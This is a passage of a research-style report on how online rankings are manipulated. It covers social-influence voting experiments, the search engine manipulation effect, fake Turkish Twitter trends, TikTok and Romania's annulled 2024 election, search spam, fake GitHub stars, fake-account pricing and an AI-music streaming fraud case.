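In a simple model of how long this takes, a share f of listeners choose on merit and the rest copy earlier choices in proportion to the download counts. The gap between a song's current share of downloads and the share it would get if everyone chose on merit then shrinks in proportion to n^(−f), where n is the total number of downloads so far. For example, suppose 80% of independent listeners prefer the first of two songs, but the second gets 100 fake downloads before anyone arrives. If 30% of listeners choose on merit, the better song catches up after about 2,500 real downloads.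 If half do, it takes about 600. A song may stay available long enough to recover this way, but a false topic on a trending list may have its effect within an hour.

### Random votes on real websites

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran an experiment on a real news site where users vote comments up or down. They gave randomly chosen comments a single up-vote or down-vote and compared their final scores with those of untouched comments. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, and the researchers could not name the site for legal reasons.

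Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that one up-vote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. Down-votes had no lasting effect on average, because some readers followed them while others corrected them, and the two reactions cancelled out. Aral wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review (2014) that the upward bias persisted over five months.

At least part of the early up-vote's effect on scores came from changing people's opinions. The up-vote could also have raised scores by attracting more of the people who vote up everything. The researchers could check this because they observed the same users many times. Taylor reports little sign that the false votes drew in a different kind of voter, and the proportion of up-votes changed within the same groups of users.

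*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment with 93,019 posts on Reddit, where scores also determine position. Every two minutes, the researchers' program took the newest post and assigned it an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, with a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the program recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote.

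An up-vote raised the average final score by 11%, and a down-vote lowered it by 5%. Most posts finished with a score of 2 or less with or without these votes, and the votes had the most effect on posts that did well. An up-voted post was 24.6% more likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 2,000. The delay made little difference.

Glenski and Weninger also tried this on comments. An up-vote did not reliably raise the average score, but a down-vote cut it by 37%. They suspect this is because Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so one down-vote can hide a comment in a busy thread. The 37% figure warrants some caution. The program was supposed to assign comments to the three groups with equal probability, but the groups contain 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments, a difference far too large to be chance. More comments probably went missing from some groups than from others.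 The groups of posts are nearly equal in size, so those results are more trustworthy.

The two experiments found different effects of negative manipulation, and the sites' designs offer a plausible explanation. The unnamed site listed comments by time, so a down-voted comment kept its place and readers who thought the vote unfair could correct it. On Reddit a down-vote also moves an item down, so fewer people see it and can correct the vote. False promotion is more open to correction because it shows the item to more people, who may reject it.

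The researchers in these experiments added one vote to each item and weren't trying to make particular items win. Another group, funded by Radio Free Asia, used fake accounts to promote and bury chosen posts on Reddit, and later apologised. According to Vice's *Researchers Apologize for Gaming Reddit with Fake Accounts*, they easily got posts to the front page of a forum on network security. They had less success in the much busier world news forum, though they could still push posts down there, in one case from 70 points to 30. They didn't choose posts at random, so it is unclear how those posts would have done without the manipulation.

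### Reordered search results

People mostly click on results near the top of a search. In one analysis of about 300 million clicks, 32.5% went to the first result and 91.5% to the first page. Quality could explain this if search engines put the best pages first, but it is less likely to explain why the last result on the first page got 140% more clicks than the first result on the second. The two are adjacent in the ranking and probably similar in quality. Reddit's list of popular posts shows a comparable break. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the list every two minutes for 11 months and found that activity dropped sharply below rank 80. They only observed the list, however, and activity itself helps posts rise, so rank may not explain the whole drop.

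The psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether position also changes opinions in five experiments published in 2015. The experiments are reprinted in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), Epstein's testimony to a US Senate committee. Participants read short biographies of the candidates in an election and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine, which offered everyone the same 30 real web pages, and said again whom they would vote for. Pages favouring one candidate came first for some participants, and pages favouring an opponent came first for others. The American experiments also had a neutral group.

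The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each, and the fourth was online, with 2,100 Americans. All four used the 2010 Australian election, which the participants knew almost nothing about. The fifth recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 general election. Epstein and Robertson measured the effect as "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in the number of people choosing the candidate their search results favoured. It ranged from 37% to 63% in the American experiments and was 10.6% in India. They could also hide the bias by placing one page favouring the other candidate near the top. Nobody in the third San Diego experiment showed awareness of the bias, and only 0.5% did in India.

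Epstein has since led several replications. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the online experiment with the 2015 British election and got 39.0%, compared with 37.1% before. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used 2016 data to test topics other than elections, including only people without strong views. They found increases of 25.0% for opinions on artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay. They cite 15 works as full or partial replications, but at least eight are from Epstein's own research programme.

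### What the percentages mean

The measure makes the effect sound larger than it is because it divides the gain by the number of people who already preferred the favoured side. The table shows it alongside the gain as a share of everyone who saw biased results, calculated from the published counts.

| Experiment | People shown biased results | Chose the favoured side before | Chose it after | Relative increase | Gain as share of all |
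|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22% |
| San Diego, second | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 28% |
| San Diego, third | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 19% |
| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 | 155 | 25.0% | 13% |

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objected that the measure adds up the shifts towards all the candidates, though a real manipulator would favour only one. With three candidates, the measure can exceed 100%. Zweig recalculated the Indian result separately for each candidate and found that between 2% and 4% of voters shifted.

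In the American online experiment, 54% of the neutral group chose Julia Gillard after searching, compared with 70% of those whose results favoured Gillard and 33% of those whose results favoured Tony Abbott. These differences are still large, and they don't depend on the disputed measure.

Epstein and Robertson also estimated the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could overturn in a two-candidate race:

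W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters who are online, u is the share of those who are undecided, and VMP is vote manipulation power. If 80% are online, 10% of them are undecided and VMP is 25%, then W is 2%. The formula works if the undecided voters start out evenly divided, although Zweig rejects it because, as Zweig correctly notes, VMP is not the proportion of them who switch. In the example, they make up 8% of the electorate, 4% for each candidate. A 25% increase takes the favoured candidate to 5% and leaves the other with 3%, a lead of 2 points. Each switch changes the margin by two votes because one candidate gains a vote and the other loses one.

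The estimate's inputs are easier to criticise than its algebra. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* notes that the estimate assumes the same effect on every undecided voter, and that not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates. The headline figures are also selective. For India, Epstein and Robertson raised the result from 10.6% to 19.8% by leaving out the 56 people who moved against the bias. Leaving out everyone who moved in that direction would produce a positive figure even if the ranking had no effect. The often-quoted 80% comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. As Zweig notes, anyone who checks enough subgroups will find an extreme one by chance.

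However, chance cannot explain the effect as a whole. The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* counted 60 comparisons across the five experiments, all in the predicted direction, and asked how to reconcile that with the evidence that real elections are hard to swing. Part of the answer must be that the participants had little other information about the candidates. In the American online experiment, vote manipulation power was 38.7% among people unfamiliar with the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew them better. The Indian voters, who knew their candidates well, shifted their preferences least.

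Participants also gave their second answer immediately after searching. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect may be temporary, though they expect repeated searches to strengthen it. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a 2025 paper from the same line of research, reports larger shifts after several exposures to similarly biased content. These findings don't show how much of the shift lasts until election day, by which time voters have also heard from friends, newspapers and the other side.

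The experiments are weaker evidence about manipulation by outsiders, because the experimenters controlled the whole list and could put nearly all the pages favoring one candidate above those favoring another. A search company could do the same, but an operator who fakes links or publishes new pages usually moves only a few results. The experiments did not measure the effect of moving a single page, which is presumably much smaller.

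### Whether suspicion protects people

If people discounted rankings they distrusted, manipulation would lose some of its value as it became better known. The evidence from search is mixed. In the American online experiment, vote manipulation power was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed the bias and 36.3% among those who did not. Epstein and Robertson suggest that awareness may strengthen the effect. But because so few people noticed, the true figure for that group could plausibly be between 32% and 58%, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

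Randomly assigned warnings are a better test, and people who were told which way the list leaned were still influenced by it. In the 2017 replication, a banner saying that the results favoured a particular candidate cut the effect from 39.0% to 22.1%. Adding a label to each result, showing whom it favoured, cut it to 13.8%. Epstein and colleagues eliminated the effect only by alternating results for the two candidates.

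Those warnings gave people more help than a general suspicion of bots would. Someone who suspects that a post's likes are fake doesn't know how many are, or whether rival posts have fake likes too. The Music Lab and random-vote experiments don't show how such suspicion affects choices, because they presented the false numbers as genuine and took place before language models could run convincing accounts. People may trust counts less now. But they can only correct for an influence they recognise, and in a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, Reddit users said social influence had little effect on how they voted.

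### Reach is not persuasion

An item can reach more people without persuading them. In *Social Media Comments*, Donati and Song (2026) showed about a million Facebook users posts by Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation. They randomly assigned users to see a post with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. All the comments came from real people who had reacted to the same posts earlier.

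Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by about 45% compared with no comments, and clicks through to the organisation's website by 15%, which is only roughly 85 extra clicks per 250,000 people. Supportive comments had little effect. The increase came mainly from men and from conservative areas, where many users probably agreed with the criticism. Donati and Song showed each user a post only once, so they measured engagement but not any extra reach the feed might have given posts because of it.

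A second experiment, with about 5,000 people recruited online, tested how the comments affected opinions. Comments of either kind made people look at the post for almost 30 seconds longer. Opposing comments, which had helped the post most on Facebook, also made people view the organisation more negatively, made their attitudes less progressive, and reduced donations by 7.5%.

Whether the organisation loses overall depends on who the extra visitors are. If they gave as readily as the usual ones, 15% more visitors donating 7.5% less each would raise total donations by about 6%. They seem unlikely to do so, because so many of them clicked after reading an attack on the organisation. The visitors' opinions would hardly matter to someone who earns money from views, but a political campaign that judged its fake accounts by engagement could be spending money on accounts that reduce its support.

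## Records of human-run campaigns on trends, feeds and search

Unlike researchers running an experiment, outsiders studying a real campaign don't know exactly which votes or positions it altered. But a real campaign has to get past a platform's defences and satisfy whoever is paying for it. As far as anyone has shown, people ran the campaigns below with scripts, paid helpers and volunteers, so these campaigns indicate what manipulation could achieve without AI agents.

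### Fake trends in Turkey

For years, many topics reached Turkey's Twitter trends list through nonsense posts. Hundreds of accounts would post the same phrase within a few minutes, each adding a few words picked at random from a Turkish word list. One post, in translation, was "critical to be able to boil lightning rod" plus the phrase. The accounts then deleted their posts, usually within ten minutes. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues named this tactic "ephemeral astroturfing" in *The Power of Deletions* (2019).

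The tactic worked because Twitter's software ignored deletions. If the software adds each new post to the hourly count but never subtracts deleted ones, a few minutes of activity gets the same rank as a lasting conversation.

Deleting the posts also hid the attack. In 71% of the 1,650 cases that Elmas and colleagues checked, the attackers had deleted all their posts before the phrase appeared on the trending list. People who clicked on the trend didn't see the attackers' random words, and the first posts they saw were often the client's. The random words only had to make each post different enough to pass the spam filters.

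Quick deletion let the attackers use real people's accounts without the owners noticing. Of 1,031 active accounts examined, 486 appeared to belong to ordinary users who wrote their own posts and talked to others. The researchers interviewed 13 owners, who either didn't know about the attacks or felt helpless and thought they didn't matter much. To see how accounts were captured, the team opened one and gave its password to a website that promised free followers. The account then took part in 580 attacks. Changing the password did not stop the attacks because the attackers were still logged in. The team regained control only by ending every session.

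An ordinary search cannot find these attacks because it returns only posts that still exist. But Twitter also offered a live random sample of 1% of all posts, which included a timestamped notice whenever someone deleted one of them. The Internet Archive had saved this stream since 2011. Elmas and colleagues matched it to a list of every Turkish trend since 2013. They called a trend fake if the sample held at least four deleted random-word posts containing the phrase and more than 45% of all the random-word posts about it had been deleted. On 851 trends they had labelled by hand, these rules flagged no genuine trend and missed about 1% of the fakes.

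Between June 2015 and September 2019, the researchers found 19,485 phrases that 108,682 accounts had pushed. For eleven weeks in the summer of 2019, they recorded the trending lists every five minutes. On an average day, at least 47% of the trends that reached Turkey's top five were fake, as were at least 20% of those in the global top ten. These are lower bounds because the researchers saw only one post in a hundred.

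Attacked phrases typically reached the trending list about five minutes after the posts that put them there, compared with 63 minutes for other trends. Most entered the list in the top ten, and those stayed on it for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other top-ten trends.

About a third of the 6,566 phrases from 2019 were advertisements, mostly for betting sites. Another 1,219 were appeals to the government, for example to hire food engineers or pardon prisoners, and 802 concerned party politics. Slogans for the governing party or against the opposition outnumbered those for the main opposition party by about four to one. However, the same groups of accounts often promoted rival parties, which suggests the accounts belonged to businesses that would work for anyone.

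Elmas and colleagues reported the attack to Twitter in July 2019. Twitter acknowledged it but declined to make changes because it considered the attack a spam detection issue, not a software vulnerability. The researchers had suggested sharply lowering a topic's rank for each deleted post, but that might have let anyone bury a genuine topic by posting about it and deleting the posts. Subtracting deleted posts from the count would have removed most of the benefit to attackers without that risk.

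Twitter removed accounts instead. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) extended the record to the end of 2022 and found about 29,000 fake trends and 212,000 accounts. The table shows how the problem shrank and then returned.

| Period | Average share of Turkey's daily top five that was fake |
|---|---|
| June to September 2019 | 47% |
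| 2020 | 21% |
| January to November 2021 | 30% |
| March 2022 | 10% |
| November 2022 | 20% |

Twitter purged the accounts in bulk at least six times. The purge of October and November 2021 stopped more than 10,000 of them, and the share of fake trends fell to a third of its earlier level, but it doubled within a year. Of the accounts that still existed in 2023, 65% had made their first attack more than a year after they were opened, so the operators seem to have kept accounts in reserve or bought them from someone who did. About 40% of the accounts that Elmas had seen attack only once were gone, as were about 40% of those seen attacking more than twenty times, which suggests that Twitter removed accounts in batches rather than responding to what each one did.

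The purges forced operators to replace accounts but did not fix the flaw that made the accounts useful. In February 2023, 200 accounts took the phrase "Elon Musk ruined Twitter" to first place in Twitter's trends in Turkey and eighth worldwide. AI agents would have added little to attacks like these. They could write much better posts, but hardly anyone would see them before they were deleted.

### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

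A campaign on a recommendation feed is harder to reconstruct because each viewer sees a different feed and only the company has the full record. The best-known and most disputed case is Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent nationalist, won the first round on 24 November, and the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the result on 6 December. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) explains that the court relied partly on intelligence findings that Russian operations had manipulated social media to promote Georgescu, in violation of Romanian electoral law.

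There is good evidence that supporters organised to get Georgescu's message into people's feeds. Investigators at DFRLab, a research group that studies online influence campaigns, found that the campaign used the messaging app Telegram to send material to thousands of volunteers. The campaign told them to personalise the material before posting it, which helped it get past filters for repetitive content. The volunteers varied the posts by hand, which an AI agent could do automatically. Albert notes that coordinating volunteers this way isn't necessarily illegal. There is also evidence that paid influencers evaded TikTok's ban on political advertising.

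The campaigning group Global Witness tested TikTok's recommendations and found that they strongly favoured Georgescu over the rival candidate Elena Lasconi. The test did not establish the cause, because a feed that learns from viewing time would also favour a candidate whose videos people wanted to watch. Albert leaves open how much of the difference came from manipulation.

TikTok's own figures for fake accounts vary greatly. In December 2024, a TikTok executive told members of the European Parliament that the company had disrupted two small groups of accounts days after the vote. The group supporting Georgescu had 1,781 followers, while Georgescu's own account had 527,000, according to ABC News' *TikTok defends handling of Romania election content in grilling by EU lawmakers*. TikTok later reported that in December 2024, 27,217 accounts run through a seller of fake engagement had tried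 to promote Georgescu and the party AUR by posting comments on a large scale, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

The claim that Russia directed a large hidden network before the vote is still an allegation. TikTok told the Romanian authorities and the European Commission that it had neither found nor received evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts, according to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*. The House Judiciary Committee made TikTok's statement public in *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report that draws on documents the committee subpoenaed from technology companies. Neither source is neutral, since the committee accuses Europe in the report's subtitle of a "decade-long campaign to censor the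 global internet", and TikTok has an interest in minimising what happened on its service.

TikTok's denial and its report of 27,217 accounts can both be true. A company that sells comments to anyone who pays is different from a network under Russian control, and TikTok dates this activity to December, after the first round. The report shows that someone used fake accounts on a large scale to promote Georgescu, but not who paid for them or whether similar accounts had raised the ranking of his videos before 24 November.

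The European Commission is investigating whether TikTok met its legal duties, rather than who manipulated the election. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) require very large platforms to assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A platform can therefore comply even if some manipulation succeeds, or break the law without taking part in any. The Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) covers the risk that coordinated or automated accounts exploit TikTok's recommender system, and TikTok's handling of political advertising. In both areas, the Commission is also examining whether TikTok allowed for the particular regions and languages involved in national elections.

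It is hard to decide how much care is enough. Albert reports that TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it could not form an opinion on the company's measures without knowing the criteria behind the Commission's case. Much of the coordination took place on Telegram, which wasn't subject to these duties because the Commission had not designated it as a very large platform.

Lupu (2026) reports in *Eșecul prevenției online în 2024* that Slovakia, Luxembourg, Slovenia, Austria and Ireland all arranged meetings with platforms before their 2024 votes, but Romania asked for one only after the first round. The Romanian regulator replied that the DSA does not require such meetings. The Commission asked TikTok for information on 29 November, ordered it to preserve data on 5 December and opened formal proceedings on 17 December.

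Two years later, the Commission has not announced a decision. In February 2026, a Commission spokesman called TikTok "extremely cooperative", according to Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU’s probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026). In September, Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs a European Parliament committee on protecting democracy, called on the Commission to publish its findings, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026). On 8 October, the Commission was still requesting large amounts of evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). In November, Veridica's *Breaking Fake News* reported that the outcome was still awaited.

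The DSA sets no deadline. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, a maximum Lupu puts at close to two billion dollars. The Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's feed on 6 November 2026, but that finding concerns users' mental health, not the election (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

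### Bought links, mass-produced pages and rented reputations

Search spam has a longer history, and much of it consists of spammers finding a new source of reputation whenever Google discounts the old one. In 2011, the New York Times investigated why the American department store J.C. Penney ranked at or near the top of Google for searches as different as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". A search specialist working for the newspaper found 2,015 pages with suspicious links to the store, many of them on sites unrelated to clothes or furniture. These exploited Google's PageRank algorithm, which uses the links to a page to estimate its importance.

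Google manually demoted J.C. Penney after a journalist asked about the scheme, which had worked for months on some of the most valuable searches in American retail. Across 59 searches, the store's average position fell from 1.3 on 1 February to 52 on 10 February. J.C. Penney said it had not authorised the links, and it fired its search consultants.

Google automated part of this work in 2012 with an update called Penguin, which lowered the rank of sites that had artificial links pointing to them. Since 2016, Penguin has mostly ignored such links instead of demoting the site. This also makes sabotage harder, because a shop could otherwise lower a competitor's rank by buying bad links to its site.

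Mass-produced pages exploit the other main signal, the text. A publisher finds out what people search for and produces a cheap page for every phrase, so that one of its pages matches almost any query. Google's 2011 Panda update targeted these content farms. In March 2024, Google replaced an older rule against automatically generated text with a ban on "scaled content abuse", meaning many pages produced mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help readers. The new rule applies whether people, software or both wrote the pages. Google therefore doesn't have to prove who wrote a page, but it has to judge the publisher's purpose.

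The same announcement introduced a rule against "site reputation abuse", in which a trusted website lets another business publish pages under its address and the pages rank well because of the host's reputation. Google's example was an educational site carrying a third party's reviews of payday loans. This practice gets around rankings based on trusted seeds, because the rented pages already have some score. Google also banned buying expired web addresses for the reputation they had accumulated.

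Publishers responded to the reputation rule by arguing that their own staff supervised the rented sections. In November 2024, Google said that pages meant to exploit its ranking would break the rule however much the host was involved. News publishers objected that Google was penalising a legitimate source of income. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the policy treats them fairly under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on how the largest platforms deal with other businesses. TikTok, by contrast, is under investigation for possibly doing too little against manipulation.

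The most careful measurement of search spam predates these rules. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues followed 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the reviews in the search results contained affiliate links, which pay the author a commission when a reader buys something, compared with only a small share of the reviews in a large general collection of web pages. Pages with more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text. Search engine updates reduced spam, but usually only temporarily.

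An affiliate link does not make a review spam, and the study found the line between affiliate reviews and spam increasingly blurred. Google objected that product reviews are a narrow part of search and that the study had found Google's results improving. Both points are fair, but product reviews are a sensible place to look for manipulation because a high position earns money most directly there.

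Newer figures are less informative. Google said in April 2024 that its changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, but outsiders cannot check how it measured this. In 2025 the marketing company Graphite estimated that AI had written about half of new English-language articles online but only 14% of those that ranked in Google's results. The estimate depends on software that guesses whether AI wrote a text, and many of the AI articles were probably not spam. If the estimate is roughly right, publishing many pages is much easier than getting them ranked.

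### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub is the main website where programmers share code. Users can star a project (called a repository), and many programmers treat the number of stars as a sign of quality when deciding what to install. Investors look at star counts too. Stars also help a project get onto GitHub Trending, the site's list of projects that are attracting attention.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched public records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two patterns that sellers of stars find hard to avoid. In the first, an account starred one project and then did almost nothing else. In the second, a group of accounts repeatedly starred the same projects within short periods, because a seller with a fixed set of accounts has to deliver each order on time.

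The search found about six million suspected fake stars. Many were on popular repositories that had probably not bought them, because fake accounts also star well-known repositories to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories where fake stars made up more than a tenth of all stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of the stars received. That left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.8 million stars.

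Fake stars were never more than about 1% of all stars in a month, but they were concentrated on relatively few projects. In July 2024, the worst month, one in six of the repositories that received at least 50 stars had a suspected fake-star campaign. Most of these projects seem to have been traps named to look like pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and those that the researchers could inspect often contained malicious code. One had 111 stars, at least 109 of them apparently fake, and its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. Among the projects that GitHub had not deleted, AI software was the most common category after spam and malware.

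By January 2025, 90% of the suspected repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. He and colleagues take this as support for their method. But GitHub may have removed the repositories for malware or piracy without looking at their stars, so the removals are better evidence that the projects were harmful than that their stars were fake. In a test on a malware campaign that others had already exposed, the method found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. The researchers acknowledge that even if 99% of the repositories they flagged had bought stars, about 180 owners would be innocent, so they named only projects that were obviously malicious.

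Fake stars rarely got a project onto GitHub Trending. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories (0.4%) appeared there. He et al. say GitHub's ranking software filtered out most of the rest. That may be right, but the archive they used covered only five programming languages, and many buyers probably wanted just enough stars to make a malicious download look safe.

For projects that bought stars to attract real users, the benefit lasted less than two months, after which the fake stars became a liability. This fits the Music Lab finding that false popularity can fade as people judge the product for themselves. But because owners chose whether to buy stars, it is hard to separate the effect of the stars from the weaknesses of projects that needed them. Two months is also long enough for some buyers. About 84% of the suspected repositories were active for less than ten days, and later damage to a project's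 reputation doesn't matter to someone who uses it to distribute malware for a week.

### What caught campaigns leave out

Each of these records covers only the campaigns that its method could detect, and those differ from the rest in predictable ways. The rule that Elmas and colleagues used, for example, requires at least four deleted posts in a 1% sample. If each post has a 1% chance of entering the sample, an attack with 1,000 posts has a 99% chance of having at least four posts in it. The chance falls to 57% with 400 posts and 14% with 200. The rule would usually have missed an attack as small as the one that took the phrase about Elon Musk to first place.

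This also affects estimates of how well manipulation works. Elmas and colleagues searched the same sample for attacked hashtags that never trended, and calculated that 94.8% of attacks got their phrase onto the list. The true success rate is probably lower, as the researchers recognised, because small attacks are more likely both to fail and to be missed. Estimates can also be too low, because a platform that catches the clumsiest operators early will record many failures and miss the competent operators' successes.

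Detectors also catch operators through habits they had no reason to change. The Turkish attackers kept using random words because these worked, and the words made the attacks detectable. An AI agent could write ordinary sentences instead, which the first rule would miss. The mass deletions would still be visible, and a second version of the detector that ignored wording performed almost as well. In 2020 it found no such attacks outside Turkey, but by 2023 Elmas had seen them in Brazil and the United States. On GitHub, He and colleagues ignored any project with fewer than 50 suspected stars, so a seller who delivered 40 stars per project would not appear in the results, however many customers they had.

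Platform reports are also incomplete because each company decides what to look for and what to publish. TikTok's figures on Romania and Meta's account of its 2026 takedowns cover only the networks that each company found and chose to disclose. A rise in these numbers can mean more manipulation, better detection or a change in what the company reports.

A complete record of manipulated rankings would still not show what effect the manipulation had. An advertisement for a café in the Turkish city of Samsun reached the trends list, but only the fake accounts posted about it. In September 2018, the same technique put "Syrians Get Out" on the list, and that slogan started a public argument. Politicians and newspapers took it up, and at least five academic studies treated it as the work of genuine users.

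Elections are harder still to interpret, because nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the manipulation. Attackers repeatedly pushed slogans against Ekrem İmamoğlu onto Turkey's trends list in 2019, but he still won the Istanbul election. In Romania, Georgescu won the first round after a campaign that included organised and possibly fake promotion. Neither result shows whether manipulation changed the vote. Twitter's purges offer a better test, because they abruptly cut the number of fake trends for reasons unrelated to any one client. If visits to the advertised betting sites fell at the same time, that would be decent evidence that the trends had been bringing in customers.

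## Court cases, prices and payouts: what manipulated ranking costs and earns

The main cost of faking engagement for profit is easy to find, because vendors advertise what they charge to get a fake account past a platform's checks. Earnings are usually secret, but American prosecutors have quoted the emails of a man who collected millions of dollars in royalties from automated listeners. Those emails contain most of the figures needed to work out when a fake account pays for itself.

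### The price of a fake account

Most platforms make new users enter a code sent by text message. Vendors with banks of thousands of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them to customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these codes in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the researchers identified 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and that they calculate the index from four of these at a time. According to the method quoted in beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index*, the vendors had to publish machine-readable prices and stock, and sell codes about as good as their competitors'. The index therefore measures list prices at large, open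 vendors, and misses private deals and governments that run their own equipment. The table gives averages for the year to July 2025.

| Country, all platforms | Price of a code | Platform, all countries | Price of a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
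| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

Accounts verified with Japanese or Australian phone numbers are expensive because of the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo identification in those countries. Such rules protect a country less than the prices suggest, since an account opened with a Russian number can post about an American election on Facebook and few readers will notice. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts have visible phone numbers, so operators on those apps need local numbers. Prices for WhatsApp and Telegram accounts rose by an average of 15% and 12% respectively in the 30 days before 61 national elections, while the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations were buying the accounts, which is reasonable, though the price data don't show who the buyers were.

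The cheapest verification codes often fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one big vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block. If a vendor charges the average American price of 26 cents for every attempt, a working account costs $1.24 at 21% and 29 cents at 90%. These rates cover only registration, and a new account may still disappear a week later.

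An AI agent can fill in the registration form for an account, but it still needs a phone number. Labour matters more in the price of engagement, such as likes and comments, than in the price of accounts. According to figures on the website of the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments in 2022 and 2023. One comment therefore cost as much as 50 likes. Part of that difference was probably the cost of writing the comments, which language models can now do very cheaply.

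### Accounts stored for later

New accounts attract suspicion, so old ones are worth more to scammers. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes more than 575,000 Facebook accounts that someone had mass-produced, mostly in Pakistan, and then hardly used. Meta believes the operator was letting them age, probably to supply other people's scams, but can't rule out that the operator planned to use them. At 8 cents each, the Cambridge average for Meta, verification codes for all of them would have cost about $46,000. Meta does not explain how the accounts got through verification, so the operator may have paid more or less.

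Dormant accounts are difficult to find because they do nothing suspicious. Meta relied on traces left at registration and on the account names. Software had generated the names as unpronounceable strings of Hindi letters, roughly like "SSSSS KKKKK" in English. A language model would have written ordinary names, so this clue won't last. Anyone who wants half a million accounts quickly will find it harder to avoid registering them in sudden bursts.

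Agents add little to an account that only has to stay idle. They could simulate ordinary activity on it, which might raise its price, but the account would then also produce the behaviour that detectors are designed to flag.

### Michael Smith's automated listeners

A music service generally sets aside a percentage of its revenue for royalties and divides this pool according to plays. If the pool is R, real listeners account for N plays and one operator's bots for F, the operator receives

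payout = R × F / (N + F)

The service pays out the same total, R, whether or not some plays are fake, so the money paid for fake plays comes from other musicians. If 1% of plays are fake, those musicians get 1% less.

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, exploited this from about 2017 to 2024. The indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), quotes an email he sent himself in October 2017 that lists 1,040 accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent a play, Smith expected $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. At that rate, each account has to start a new song every 2 minutes and 16 seconds, day and night.

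Smith soon ran short of music, because services noticed when an obscure song got too many plays and he had to spread the plays over a large catalogue. From 2018, the head of an AI music company supplied him with thousands of songs a week, and eventually hundreds of thousands in all. They appeared under titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Baseball". A billion plays spread over 50,000 songs would come to 20,000 each, which is far less conspicuous than a billion plays of one song. According to the indictment, spreading them over tens of thousands of songs would mean only a couple of plays each, which is a miscalculation.

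Smith used AI only to make the songs, and simple scripts played them. The full title of the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) calls the crime "Super Intelligence-Assisted", which overstates how sophisticated the playback software was. The scheme didn't need a high rank or human listeners, because the services paid directly for each play.

The companies involved suspected Smith early. A distributor warned him about one song in March 2018 and announced in October that it would remove all his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud in March 2019. Smith denied everything and kept collecting royalties for years. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some American songwriting royalties, did not halt its payments to him until spring 2023.

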